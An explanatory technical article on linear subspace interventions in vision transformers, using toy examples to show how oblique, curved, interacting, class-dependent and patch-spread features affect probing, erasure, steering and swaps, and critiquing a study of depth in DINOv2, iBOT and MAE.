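# Limits of linear subspace interventions on non-linearly entangled features in vision models

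## What a linear subspace intervention does to a vision model's features

A vision model is a neural network that processes an image in layers. Its *representation* of the image at a given layer is the vector (a list of numbers), or set of vectors, that it computes there. In a *linear subspace intervention*, a researcher edits the representation by choosing a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat space through the origin, then keeping, removing, replacing or shifting the part of the vector that lies in it. Such edits help researchers find where a model holds information about distance or colour, delete information, and change the model's output. They require little more computation than a matrix multiplication. They do exactly what the researcher intends when each property of the image, or *feature*, has its own directions in the space of representations, but much of the research on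 the method concerns features that may not have such directions.

### From an image to patch tokens

Most of these models are vision transformers, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, built by changing the language transformer as little as possible. The model cuts an image of H × W pixels into N = HW/P² square patches of P × P pixels. For example, a 224 × 224 image cut into 16 × 16 patches gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each of these holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which a learned linear map turns into a vector of fixed length D. The model adds a learned position vector to each patch's vector and puts one extra learned vector, the *class token*, at the start of the sequence.

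The sequence then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, a self-attention step mixes information across all positions, and a small multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each position separately. Each step adds its output to the vector already at that position. The vector at a patch's position is its *patch token*. After the first layer, a patch token also contains information from elsewhere in the image. The "Large" model has 24 layers and D = 1,024, so at each layer the patch tokens of an image form a table Z of 196 rows and 1,024 columns.

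Researchers call a trained network a *backbone* when they build something on top of it, and a *frozen* backbone when they hold all its weights fixed and train only the added part. Four ways of training backbones recur in this research:

- **DINOv2**, from Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, trains a "student" network to match a "teacher", a slowly updated average of the student's own past weights, both on the class token across different crops of an image and on patches hidden from the student.
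- **MAE**, the masked autoencoder of He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, hides about 75% of the patches, trains an encoder and a small decoder to reconstruct the missing pixels, and then discards the decoder.
- **iBOT**, from Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *iBOT*, trains a student to predict a teacher's output for masked patch tokens and to match the teacher's class token, a recipe on which DINOv2 later built.
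- **CLIP**, which *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced, trains an image encoder and a text encoder on 400 million image–caption pairs so that, within a batch, each image's vector lies closest to that of its own caption.

### Reading a feature with a linear probe

Researchers test whether a frozen representation contains some property by training a small predictor, called a *probe*, on it. A linear probe computes zWᵀ plus a constant, where z is the representation written as a row and W is a matrix of learned weights with one row per output. The idea goes back to Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which found that classes became steadily easier to separate linearly in deeper layers.

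A linear probe measures how accessible information is, which is not quite the same as how much information there is. On the ImageNet classification benchmark, a linear probe reached 81.0% accuracy on the Large iBOT model and 73.5% on the Large MAE model. When the two teams retrained their whole networks on the task, the accuracies were nearly equal, at 84.8% for iBOT and 84.9% for MAE. Retraining changes the representation, so the later figures do not measure what the frozen one held, but they are a reason not to treat low linear-probe accuracy as proof that the information is missing.

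A tiny case shows what a probe reads. Take representations with three coordinates and a probe with two outputs, call them distance and brightness, whose weights are

W = [ 3 4 0 ; 0 0 1 ].

For z = (2, 1, 3), the distance output is 3·2 + 4·1 = 10 and the brightness output is 3. *Singular value decomposition* (SVD) factors any such matrix as W = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are *orthonormal*, meaning each has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others. Σ holds the singular values, largest first, which measure how strongly the probe responds along each column of V. U turns the results into the probe's outputs. Here the columns of V are (0.6, 0.8, 0), with singular value 5, and (0, 0, 1), with singular value 1.

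The probe's output depends only on the component of z in the span of those columns. The first k columns, written V_k, span the k-dimensional subspace to which the output is most sensitive. Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) obtained their subspaces for depth this way in *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention*. Besides taking the SVD of probe weights, researchers obtain V by averaging the difference between matched pairs of images or by using gradient descent to search for a subspace.

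### Four operations

Let the k orthonormal columns of V span the subspace. Then zV gives the k coordinates of z within the subspace, and multiplying by Vᵀ turns them back into a vector with as many entries as z. The result, zVVᵀ, is the *projection* of z, the point in the subspace nearest to z. The remainder, z − zVVᵀ, is the *complement*.

For the worked example, let V be the single column v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The coordinate of z = (2, 1, 3) along v is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. For the swap, let a second image have the representation s = (1, 3, −1). Its coordinate along v is 3, and the probe's outputs for it are 15 and −1.

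| Operation | Formula | Result | Distance | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | z | (2, 1, 3) | 10 | 3 |
| Keep | zVVᵀ | (1.2, 1.6, 0) | 10 | 0 |
| Remove | z − zVVᵀ | (0.8, −0.6, 3) | 0 | 3 |
| Shift, with a = 5 | z + av | (5, 5, 3) | 35 | 3 |
| Swap in s | z − zVVᵀ + sVVᵀ | (2.6, 1.8, 3) | 15 | 3 |

Keeping only the subspace preserves the distance output and removes the brightness output, while removing the subspace does the reverse. The shift adds the same vector to every image's vector. The swap gives the edited vector the second image's distance, 15, and leaves the first image's brightness at 3. If V held both columns, keeping the subspace would turn z into (1.2, 1.6, 3). This would remove the component (0.8, −0.6, 0), but the probe would still return 10 and 3 because its output doesn't depend on that component.

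In a vision transformer, researchers usually apply the edit to every patch token at once, as ZVVᵀ. This treats all patches alike and moves no information between them.

The swap is called an *interchange intervention*. Its best-known form is Distributed Alignment Search, by Geiger and colleagues. The method learns a rotation by gradient descent, applies it to both vectors, exchanges a fixed number of coordinates and rotates back. If the exchanged coordinates are those along the columns of V, this is the formula in the table.

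The choice of V needs care, because the direction that best reads a feature may not be the direction along which the feature moves the representation. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) illustrates this with two features, "cat" and "happy", whose vectors are not at right angles. To use made-up numbers, suppose "cat" adds (1, 0) to the representation and "happy" adds (0.6, 0.8). A probe with weights (1, −0.75) reads "cat" perfectly, since it returns 1 for the cat vector and 0 for the happy vector. A probe with weights (0, 1.25) does the same for "happy". Shifting the representation by the cat vector leaves the happy reading unchanged, but shifting it by the cat probe's weights lowers the happy reading by 0.94. Intervening on a subspace built from probe weights can therefore change features other than the one the probe reads.

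### Why intervene at all

A successful probe shows that information is present, but not whether the model's later computation depends on it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) calls the step from input to vector the *formation* of a representation and the step from vector to output its *use*. Probes give evidence about formation, while testing use requires changing the vector and observing the output. *Line of Sight* (2025) uses linear probes to detect image content in LLaVA-NeXT, a model that answers questions about images in words, and interventions to locate the route by which that content reaches the text.

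In *Interchange Interventions on Vision Models*, a small student project, Bunnapradist trained a ResNet-18, a convolutional network, to sort synthetic images into three invented classes. Each class had its own background colour and its own pair of shapes, and each kind of shape had its own colour. Bunnapradist then swapped subspace coordinates between images that differed in one feature. The network's answer changed to the class matching the new feature in 95% of cases for background colour, 76% for shape colour and 68% for shape type. A probe could have found all three features in the network without revealing that order. The test used only 60 image pairs per feature, and the order is not very surprising because background colour alone is enough to identify the class.

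The conclusion such an experiment supports depends on what takes the edited vector as input. If the model's own later layers do, as in the ResNet, the result is about the model itself. If a frozen probe does, the result is about what that probe relies on. Training a new probe after the edit tests whether a linear or non-linear predictor can still recover the information.

### The linear representation hypothesis

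The operations make sense only if features align with subspaces, an assumption usually called the *linear representation hypothesis*. Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers that had used the phrase by December 2025, 447 of them from 2025, and found that they do not all mean the same thing by it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that it is a family of hypotheses.

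Elhage and colleagues popularized the linear representation hypothesis in 2022 by writing that networks represent features as directions in activation space. Chris Olah, a co-author, later conceded in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that this wording conflates two claims. The first is that each feature is one-dimensional. The second is that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense, so the vectors of two features add when both are present, and a more intense feature has a proportionally longer vector. Olah thinks the second claim is the one that matters, and it allows features with several dimensions.

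Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, wrote the wider version down for language models. In the row notation used above, and leaving out any constant offset, it is

z = f₁V₁ᵀ + f₂V₂ᵀ + f₃V₃ᵀ + …

where fᵢ is the value of feature i for the given input, a list of dᵢ numbers, and the dᵢ columns of Vᵢ span that feature's subspace. With every dᵢ equal to 1 this is the older picture of one direction per feature. Their best-known example with dᵢ = 2 is the day of the week, which GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, both language models, arrange in order around a circle. No single direction holds the circle, but a plane does, and a plane is a linear subspace that one can keep, remove or swap whole. Not every pair of directions counts as a two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues require that no rotation or translation can split it into parts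 that vary independently, or into parts that are never active together.

*Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) makes the working assumption that, for images, one linear projection reads a whole type of attribute, such as colour or material. Colour as a whole then corresponds to a subspace, rather than each colour having its own direction. Even along a single direction, a larger value doesn't always mean a more intense feature. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes directions that encode a coordinate or a trigonometric value, where doubling the number gives a different value rather than more of the same thing. Distance to a surface seems to be a feature of this kind.

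Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, distinguish three grades of linearity for vision encoders. The representations z and z′ come from a pair of images that differ only in one concept, such as a clean room and the same room dirty.

- *Linear separability*: a linear classifier can tell clean from dirty.
- *Directional linearity*: there is one vector v such that z′ − z = αv for every pair, though the number α may differ from pair to pair.
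- *Additive linearity*: z′ − z = v for every pair.

Separability, directional linearity and additive linearity support different edits. Separability alone ensures only that a probe works. Under directional linearity, a shift along v can change an image's representation from clean to dirty, but the size of the shift needed depends on the image. Only additive linearity allows the same shift for every image.

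A single counterexample would refute the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, which covers all features that a network uses, while hardly anything could refute the weak form, which covers only some. Lee and colleagues therefore propose stating the claim for one model, one layer, one feature and one set of inputs at a time. Under their proposal, a feature is linearly represented in that setting if some linear map predicts it with an error below a stated tolerance. The result can depend on how one defines the feature. In a transformer trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes for "black" and "white" stones reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%. Researchers disagree about whether the features of vision models meet such a standard.

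Where the sum above does hold, a line of algebra gives the effect of an edit. Projecting z onto the subspace of feature 1 yields

zV₁V₁ᵀ = f₁V₁ᵀ + f₂(V₂ᵀV₁)V₁ᵀ + f₃(V₃ᵀV₁)V₁ᵀ + …

If the subspaces are orthogonal, the products V₂ᵀV₁, V₃ᵀV₁ and so on are all zero. Projecting onto feature 1's subspace then returns only feature 1, removing the subspace deletes only feature 1, and swapping in another image's component transfers only that image's value of feature 1. But a D-dimensional space has at most D mutually orthogonal directions, and Engels and colleagues, like Elhage and colleagues before them, suppose that a model holds many more features than that. They require only that unit vectors from two different subspaces have a dot product of at most some small δ. Each other feature then adds at most δ times its length to the projection, and the total stays small as long as few features are active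 in any one input.

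## Kinds of entanglement, and which of them a linear operation can undo

When the subspaces of two features are not at right angles, projecting onto one picks up part of the other. Researchers call this entanglement, but they also use the word for conditions that have little to do with angles. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) attributes some failed visualizations to "entanglement of more than 768 features" in 768-dimensional vectors, which is a shortage of dimensions. *Exploring Linear Feature Disentanglement for Neural Networks* (He, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses "linear feature disentanglement" for sorting a network's channels into those that still need a non-linear function and those that don't. This sorting concerns the network's computation more than the way features share a vector.

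*Non-linear entanglement* here means an encoding in which no linear change of coordinates gives each feature its own independent coordinates. Small examples show which conditions meet this definition and how each condition affects reading a feature with a linear probe, erasing it, steering it with a fixed vector, and swapping in its value from another image.

### Oblique directions

Suppose feature a adds a·(1, 0) to the representation z, and feature b adds b·(0.5, 0.87). Both directions have length 1, and they are 60 degrees apart. An image with a = 2 and b = 1 has z = (2.5, 0.87).

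As with the "cat" and "happy" vectors, a linear probe can read both features exactly, here with the weights (1, −0.58) for a and (0, 1.15) for b.

Erasing a by projecting out its direction leaves (0, 0.87b). This removes a completely, but it also shortens b's contribution to 0.87 of its length (the sine of 60 degrees) and turns it by 30 degrees. A newly trained probe can correct for this by rescaling, but a later layer of the model has fixed weights, so if it reads along b's original direction it now gets 0.75b. Swapping causes a similar error. If a second image has a = 5 and b = 3, its representation is (6.5, 2.6). Swapping in its component along a's direction gives (6.5, 0.87), from which the correct weights give a = 6 instead of 5 because the two images differ in b. Steering along a's own direction doesn't cause these errors.

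A change of basis solves this problem. If the two sets of probe weights are the columns of a matrix M, then zM is (a, b). One can then erase or swap the first entry and multiply by M⁻¹ to return to the original space. Erasing a this way leaves b·(0.5, 0.87), b's whole contribution. Oblique directions therefore don't make entanglement non-linear.

Overlaps between feature directions may also be a minor problem for any single pair of features. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) studied CLIP, SigLIP and DINO encoders on image sets labeled for every concept, such as shape, size and position. The average cosine between the directions of different concepts was about 0.09–0.12, or angles of 83–85 degrees. At such an angle, removing one direction shortens the other by less than 1%. Individual pairs can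 overlap more than the average, and small overlaps with many features add up.

### A curve inside its own plane

Hue runs in a circle from red through green and blue back to red. Let θ be the hue as an angle, let b be the brightness, and let z = (cos θ, sin θ, b). Hue is a single feature, but it takes up two coordinates of z.

A linear probe can return cos θ and sin θ exactly, and these determine the hue angle θ. It can't return θ itself as a number, because hues of 359 and 1 degrees have almost the same representation. It can pick out a range of hues, since cos θ exceeds about 0.87 exactly when the hue is within 30 degrees of red. As with the circle of weekdays, one can remove or swap the whole plane, here without changing brightness. Removing only one direction in the plane doesn't remove all the hue information. If cos θ is removed, for example, sin θ still separates a hue of 90 degrees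 from one of 270.

Steering with a fixed vector fails because the step needed to change the hue by a given angle has the same length for every starting hue but a different direction. The step from red (0 degrees) to green (120 degrees) is the vector (−1.5, 0.87, 0). Adding it to green should give blue, at 240 degrees, but instead gives (−2, 1.73, b), which has an angle of 139 degrees and lies 2.65 times as far from the centre as any real hue. Even when the end point is right, the straight path to it leaves the circle. Rotating the plane by 120 degrees works for every hue. A rotation is multiplication by a matrix, so it is a linear operation, although it is neither a projection nor a fixed shift.

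Hue isn't entangled with brightness by the definition above, because each has its own coordinates. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) describe the general case as a sum of points, one from each of several curved sets, each inside its own flat subspace. Their evidence comes from a language model, Llama 3.1-8B, in which representations of colours lie on a bowl-shaped surface with hue running around it. Sparse autoencoders rewrite a representation as a sum of a few learned directions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues argue that if each direction covers only a stretch of a curve, steering along one pushes the representation off the curve.

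Colour steering can succeed whether a model represents hue along a straight line or around a circle. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) tested steering on three models that answer questions about images. For every ordered pair of six colours, the experiment subtracted the original colour's vector and added the new colour's. With vectors computed from group averages, each model named the new colour at least 84.7% of the time. Because the shift was computed separately for each pair, this result is compatible with either shape. A test for curvature would have to apply one pair's shift to a third colour.

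### Interaction

Let a and b be independent, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let z = (a, b). The concept is c = ab, which is +1 when a and b are equal and −1 when they differ.

The mean of z is (0, 0) for both values of c, so any linear probe has the same average output for both. *LEACE* (2023) proves that, when the means are equal, no linear predictor does better than a constant guess under any convex loss, a family that includes the usual training losses for probes. No direction tends to rank one value of c above the other either, because with weights w₁ and w₂ the outputs are ±(w₁ + w₂) for c = +1 and ±(w₁ − w₂) for c = −1, both symmetric about zero. A threshold chosen by hand can still classify three of the four points correctly, for instance by calling c positive only when a + b > 1. The non-linear formula |a + b| − 1 equals c at all four points, and a small MLP can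 compute it.

Linear guardedness, the state in which no linear predictor beats the constant guess, therefore holds before anyone has erased anything. Can a projection hide c from non-linear probes as well? Projecting out one line in this plane leaves a single coordinate, a cos φ + b sin φ, where φ is the angle of the direction kept. Squaring it gives

(a cos φ + b sin φ)² = 1 + c sin 2φ,

since a² = b² = 1. The square reveals c unless sin 2φ = 0, which happens only if the direction kept is one of the two axes. Projecting out a line thus hides c only when that line is the axis of a or of b, and then it destroys a or b.

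Steering and swapping do no better. The usual steering vector is the difference between the two class means, which is zero here. Adding (2, 0) to flip a, and with it c, turns (−1, b) into (1, b) as intended, but it also turns (1, b) into (3, b), so it fails for half the images. Swapping the first coordinate between two images flips c only if they differ in a. Transferring c reliably requires replacing both coordinates, which also transfers a and b.

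*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports a similar outcome in language models. An MLP could read some concepts that a linear readout couldn't, and steering those concepts with a difference of means had no effect. The paper's explanation is that the steering direction doesn't line up with the model's output weights, which is different from the difference of means being zero. The result therefore agrees with the toy case but doesn't confirm its cause.

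One such concept in vision models is whether two patches show the same object. If a is +1 or −1 depending on which of two objects the first patch shows, and b is defined the same way for the second patch, then ab = +1 when the objects match. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained probes on pairs of patch tokens to predict such matches. Their linear probe added a score for one patch to a score for the other, while their quadratic probe multiplied coordinates of the two. From the middle layers of DINOv2-Large onwards, the quadratic probe was consistently better, and its best accuracy was 90.2%. Always answering "different" would score 72.6%. The best accuracy was 82.9% for CLIP and only 76.3% for MAE.

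The linear probe does poorly mainly because a sum of two separate scores can't express sameness, whatever model the scores come from. The experiment's new finding is that a product detects sameness so well. The quadratic probe projects each token onto a low-dimensional subspace and then compares the projections. The features it compares are linear within each patch, like a and b in the example, and only the comparison is nonlinear. Projecting out that subspace would remove those features, so this probe could no longer detect sameness.

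The pairing of features within objects has the same structure. A scene with a red square and a blue circle contains the same colours and shapes as one with a blue square and a red circle. If a stands for the colour of the left object and b for its shape, and the right object has the opposite of both, the product ab distinguishes the two scenes. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measure this pairing information in bits. If the two scenes are equally likely, the pairing carries one bit, and a list of the colours and shapes present carries none of it. In the vision transformers they tested, the class token held less than half of the pairing information, and most of what it held was in quadratic form.

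### A direction that depends on another feature

Umbrellas and doors can both be open (t = +1) or closed (t = −1). Suppose a model represents an umbrella as (t, 0) and a door as (0, t), so that openness lies along the first axis for umbrellas and the second for doors.

A probe with weights (1, 1) can read the attribute because it returns t for both classes, but steering with the average of the two directions fails. Scaled to length 1, that average is (0.71, 0.71). Adding it moves an umbrella 0.71 along the right axis, but also 0.71 along the axis that carries the attribute only for doors. It moves a door by the same wrong amount along the umbrellas' axis. The probe's output rises by 1.41 in both cases, so it does not reveal the error. If each of k classes had its own axis, the step along the right one would shrink to 1/√k, which is 0.32 for ten classes and 0.1 for a hundred.

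Suppose one now tries to erase the attribute by projecting out the averaged direction.

| Image | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Open umbrella | (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Closed umbrella | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| Open door | (0, 1) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| Closed door | (0, −1) | (0.5, −0.5) |

With equal numbers of umbrellas and doors, open and closed things now have the same mean, so a linear probe for t does no better than chance. An MLP does no better either, because an open umbrella and a closed door now have the same representation. The first coordinate still encodes the product of class and attribute, so anyone who knows that the image shows an umbrella can read t from its sign.

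He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. For an attribute with two values, the LEACE eraser removes at most one direction. If the attribute has non-parallel directions in two classes, some linear signal must survive within at least one of the classes, even when class and attribute are statistically independent. Removing both directions would delete the attribute, but in this example it would also delete the difference between umbrellas and doors.

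A swap along the averaged direction can even change the class. If an open umbrella, (1, 0), is given the component of a closed umbrella, (−1, 0), along that direction, the result is (0, −1), which represents a closed door. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* reports a related error in vision-language models, where steering an attribute changes the model's name for the object. Its own steering vectors caused this error a quarter as often as those of a trained linear probe. The choice of vector can therefore cause such errors too, so a changed name doesn't by itself show that the attribute's direction depends on the class.

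Zhou and colleagues write that their linear intervention on depth "struggles to unroll highly non-linear feature entanglements". In the umbrella example, to *unroll* the attribute is to undo the dependence of its direction on the class. The map

(x, y) → (x + y, |x| − |y|)

sends umbrellas to (t, 1) and doors to (t, −1). The attribute now has the first coordinate to itself, and the class has the second. One can change the first coordinate, map back, and get the right result for both classes. No invertible linear map can do this, because it would have to send (1, 0) and (0, 1) to vectors along the same line, and an invertible matrix never makes two different lines coincide. This case is therefore non-linear entanglement in the full sense.

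The circle of hues is similar, since the direction of a small change in hue depends on the hue itself. But a whole circle can't be flattened onto a line without a cut, and some other separations are provably impossible for any continuous map.

The most direct evidence of how common such varying directions are comes from language models. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026), 42% of the variation in steering directions came from a concept appearing differently in different contexts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering worked better when the directions from individual examples agreed more closely with the average direction. In the umbrella example, that agreement, measured as a cosine, is 0.71.

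Uselis and colleagues provide indirect evidence about vision encoders. They used averaging to get one vector for each value of each concept, then tested how well the sum of an image's vectors predicted its representation. The sums explained 40–60% of the variance, against 12–42% for a random baseline. Oblique directions and a circle in its own plane would score 100%, because the averages can take any form. The umbrellas and doors example would score 50%, as would the interaction example with a and c as its concepts. (These toy scores leave out the rescaling that Uselis and colleagues applied.) The encoders scored well below 100%, which suggests something beyond angles and self-contained curves, but the score doesn't distinguish an interaction from a direction that depends on another feature.

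### Information spread over several patches

A property can also be hard to read because no single patch token holds it. Suppose one patch holds only the number d + n and another holds only n, where d is a distance and n is something unrelated, such as lighting strength. Let d and n be independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1 and 99. The best prediction of d from the first patch alone explains 1% of d's variance, and the second patch alone explains none of it. An MLP that takes one patch at a time can't improve on this, because the best predictor is already linear for these normal distributions. But subtracting the second number from the first gives d exactly.

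To a per-patch probe this resembles entanglement, but it is a different condition. Write the two patches as one long vector and it becomes

(d + n, n) = d·(1, 0) + n·(1, 1),

which is just a pair of oblique directions, 45 degrees apart. A change of basis on the whole set of tokens separates them. The usual edits treat every patch alike, though, and adding the same amount to both patches leaves their difference, and so d, exactly as it was. Shifting the first patch alone does work. The price of treating the tokens as one vector is size. For the "Large" transformer with 196 patches, that vector has 196 × 1,024 = 200,704 coordinates, so fitting a linear map to it takes far more data.

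Zhou and colleagues designed three probes to tell the conditions apart: a linear probe and an MLP that each take a single patch, and a DPT decoder, a larger network that combines patches. They attribute the MLP's gain over the linear probe to non-linear entanglement within patches, and the decoder's further gain to information being spread across patches. In the two-patch example, all of the gain would come from the decoder. But the decoder is also non-linear, so its gain could equally come from interactions between patches, such as whether two of them show the same object. Adding a linear probe that combines patches would help to separate these explanations.

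Spread and interaction can occur together. Huang and colleagues found that pairing information was largely missing from the class token, but that the full set of patch tokens held nearly all of it. They recovered it with a simplified attention probe, which combines patches.

### Correlation and superposition

Features can be correlated in the data without being entangled in the model's encoding. Let z = (a, b) again, with each feature on its own axis, but suppose that a and b are equal in 90% of images. Removing a's axis deletes everything the model encoded about a separately, but a probe can still guess a correctly 90% of the time by copying b. Correlation can also make an eraser remove too much. The mean of z is (1, 0.8) when a = +1 and (−1, −0.8) when a = −1. An eraser that makes these means equal by removing one direction has to remove the direction that joins them. That direction leans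 39 degrees from a's axis towards b's, so removing it damages b even though the model encoded the two features on separate axes.

In the erasure paper, He and colleagues call a guess based on such a correlation *imputation*. They use *conditional leakage* for what the representation adds among images that share a value of the other feature. They tested 85 pairs of face attributes on CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE, applying LEACE to one attribute and holding the other fixed. New probes still ranked a face with the erased attribute above one without it 86–90% of the time on average, where chance is 50%. Correlation with the attribute held fixed can't explain that, though correlation with some third attribute might. For CLIP, a linear probe reached only 58%, so most of the remaining information was not linearly readable.

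In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) varied the correlation directly. Working with language models, they trained sparse autoencoders on sentences in which two concepts had a correlation of 0.1 or 0.9, then steered the feature that best matched each concept. In one small model, with one type of autoencoder, the effect on the intended concept averaged only 0.29 times the combined effect on the others at the low correlation, and 0.31 times at the high one. Correlation in the training data was evidently not the main cause of the side effects, and neither was interaction between features, since steering two at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. Overlapping directions, like the pair 60 degrees apart, could produce both results.

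*Superposition* means that a model represents more features than it has dimensions. For example, three features can lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). These directions sum to zero, so an image with all three features at full strength has the same representation as an image with none, and no method could tell them apart. If at most one feature is active at a time, the reading along the first direction is −0.5 when another feature is at full strength, and setting negative readings to zero corrects this.

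Strictly, superposition meets the definition of non-linear entanglement, since three features in a plane can't have independent coordinates. But each feature still has a fixed direction, and adding dimensions would remove the entanglement. The interaction and the umbrella example, by contrast, are entangled with only two features in two dimensions. Curved features do use up dimensions faster than straight ones. Bhalla and colleagues say that superposition arises when the dimensions of all the features' subspaces add up to more than the representation has, and a circle of hues adds two to that total.

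### The five cases against the four tasks

| Case | Read with a linear probe | Erase by projection | Steer with one fixed vector | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oblique directions, 60° apart | Exact | Exact after a change of basis; otherwise the other feature shrinks to 0.87 | Exact | Exact after a change of basis |
| Curve in its own plane | Exact for cos θ and sin θ | Exact if the whole plane goes | Right for one starting hue only | Exact with the whole plane |
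| Interaction, c = ab | Fails | Hides c only by destroying a or b | Fails for at least half the images | Certain only if a and b move too |
| Direction depends on class | Exact | One direction leaves t readable within each class; removing both also deletes the class | 0.71 along the right axis, 0.71 along the wrong one | One direction can change the class; the whole plane works only within a class |
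| Spread over patches | Fails per patch; exact across patches | Exact only across patches, after a change of basis | No effect if every patch gets the same shift; exact if only the first patch does | Exact only across patches, after a change of basis |

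## Depth in self-supervised vision transformers: a subspace study and what it can show

Zhou and colleagues applied the keep and remove operations to *depth*, the distance from the camera to the surface that each part of an image shows. They first ran the linear probe, the per-patch MLP and the DPT decoder on the same frozen features, to distinguish information that the features lack from information that they contain but a linear probe can't read. They then projected the features onto the directions that the linear probe relies on, to see how few directions it needs.

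### Three probes of depth

The models were the Large versions of DINOv2, iBOT and MAE. The images came from NYU Depth V2, a dataset of indoor scenes recorded with a Microsoft Kinect, a camera that also measures distance. For the main comparison, Zhou and colleagues joined each patch's tokens from layers 6, 12, 18 and 24 end to end, which gives 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 numbers per patch.

The linear probe turns these numbers into one score for each of 256 depth ranges, or *bins*. In the protocol of *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models* (2024), which several later studies follow, the bins divide the range from 0 to 10 metres evenly. The scores become a probability for each bin, and the predicted distance is the average of the bin centres weighted by those probabilities. The MLP adds a hidden layer with a non-linear function, and the DPT (*dense prediction transformer*) decoder combines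 several layers as well as many patches.

Accuracy is the share of pixels whose predicted and true distances differ by a factor of less than 1.25. For a surface 2 metres away, any prediction between 1.6 and 2.5 metres counts as correct.

| Model | Linear | MLP | DPT | Share of the linear probe's errors that the MLP removes | Share of the MLP's errors that the DPT removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
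| DINOv2 | 0.9157 | 0.9325 | 0.9483 | 20% | 23% |
| iBOT | 0.8198 | 0.8376 | 0.8524 | 10% | 9% |
| MAE | 0.6033 | 0.6390 | 0.7022 | 9% | 18% |

The MLP's gain over the linear probe, which measures entanglement, is 0.017 for DINOv2, 0.018 for iBOT and 0.036 for MAE. The decoder's further gain, which measures spread across patches, is 0.016, 0.015 and 0.063 respectively. Zhou and colleagues conclude that DINOv2's training makes depth recoverable with a linear probe, MAE's disperses it, and iBOT's falls in between.

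iBOT gains 0.0326 from the linear probe to the decoder, exactly as much as DINOv2, so it lies between the other two models only in accuracy.

MAE may also gain more from the MLP only because its linear probe leaves more errors to fix. That probe is wrong on 40% of pixels, compared with 8% for DINOv2. The MLP reduces these errors by 9% for MAE and 20% for DINOv2, so DINOv2 gains more by this measure. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses a similar measure for language models, the share of a baseline's error that a probe removes. Neither the absolute nor the relative gain is obviously the right measure, but since they rank the two models differently, the ranking is weak evidence about which model's features are more entangled.

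The differences between the models are much larger than any of these gains. MAE trails DINOv2 by 0.31 with the linear probe, 0.29 with the MLP and 0.25 with the decoder. The MLP narrows the gap by only 0.02, so entanglement that an MLP can undo explains very little of it. About four fifths of the gap remains even with the decoder, the strongest probe. The rest may be information that MAE's features lack, or information in a form that none of the three probes learned to extract.

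The comparison also doesn't isolate the training objective. *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models* points out that DINOv2's makers selected its training images using several benchmark datasets, including NYU Depth V2. DINOv2 also has smaller patches, of 14 × 14 pixels instead of 16 × 16, which gives about 30% more of them at equal image size. *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) provides better evidence that the objective matters, because it trained Large transformers on the same images with different losses. With two large crops of each image, the depth error on NYU was 40.3 with both of DINOv2's losses and 61.0 without the class-token loss, which left only the masked-patch loss. But the study used a DPT-style decoder as its probe, so the result doesn't show whether the lost accuracy had been linearly readable.

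### Two problems with the measure of entanglement

The linear probe's 256 scores are linear in the features, but the step from scores to a distance is not. Suppose that depth were encoded along a circle, z = (cos θ, sin θ), with distance proportional to θ and θ spread evenly over one full turn. A linear probe that outputs a single number could then explain at most 6/π², or 61%, of the variance in θ. A binned probe could recover the distance accurately everywhere except near the point where the circle closes, because it can give bin i a score proportional to cos(θ − θᵢ), which is linear in z and highest for the correct bin. An MLP probe would add almost no accuracy, even though the encoding is curved. DINOv2's high linear accuracy is therefore compatible with depth lying along a curve.

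The other problem is in Zhou and colleagues' layer-by-layer analysis. They found a substantial "entanglement gap" between the linear probe and a stronger decoder in most layers of iBOT and MAE, and attributed it to local non-linear structure. But this decoder contains spatial convolutions, which combine neighbouring patches. The gap therefore combines the effects of non-linear encoding and of information being spread across patches, which the per-patch MLP was meant to separate.

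### Probe capacity and control tasks

A larger probe may also score higher because it is better at learning the task, whatever the form of the features. The linear probe here has about a million weights (256 × 4,096), while a DPT probe of the same family in *From Recovery to Drop-off* (2026) has 41.8 million. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) avoids the problem by giving every model a single linear layer, so that differences in depth accuracy come from the features. This makes comparisons between models fairer, but it can't reveal non-linear encoding.

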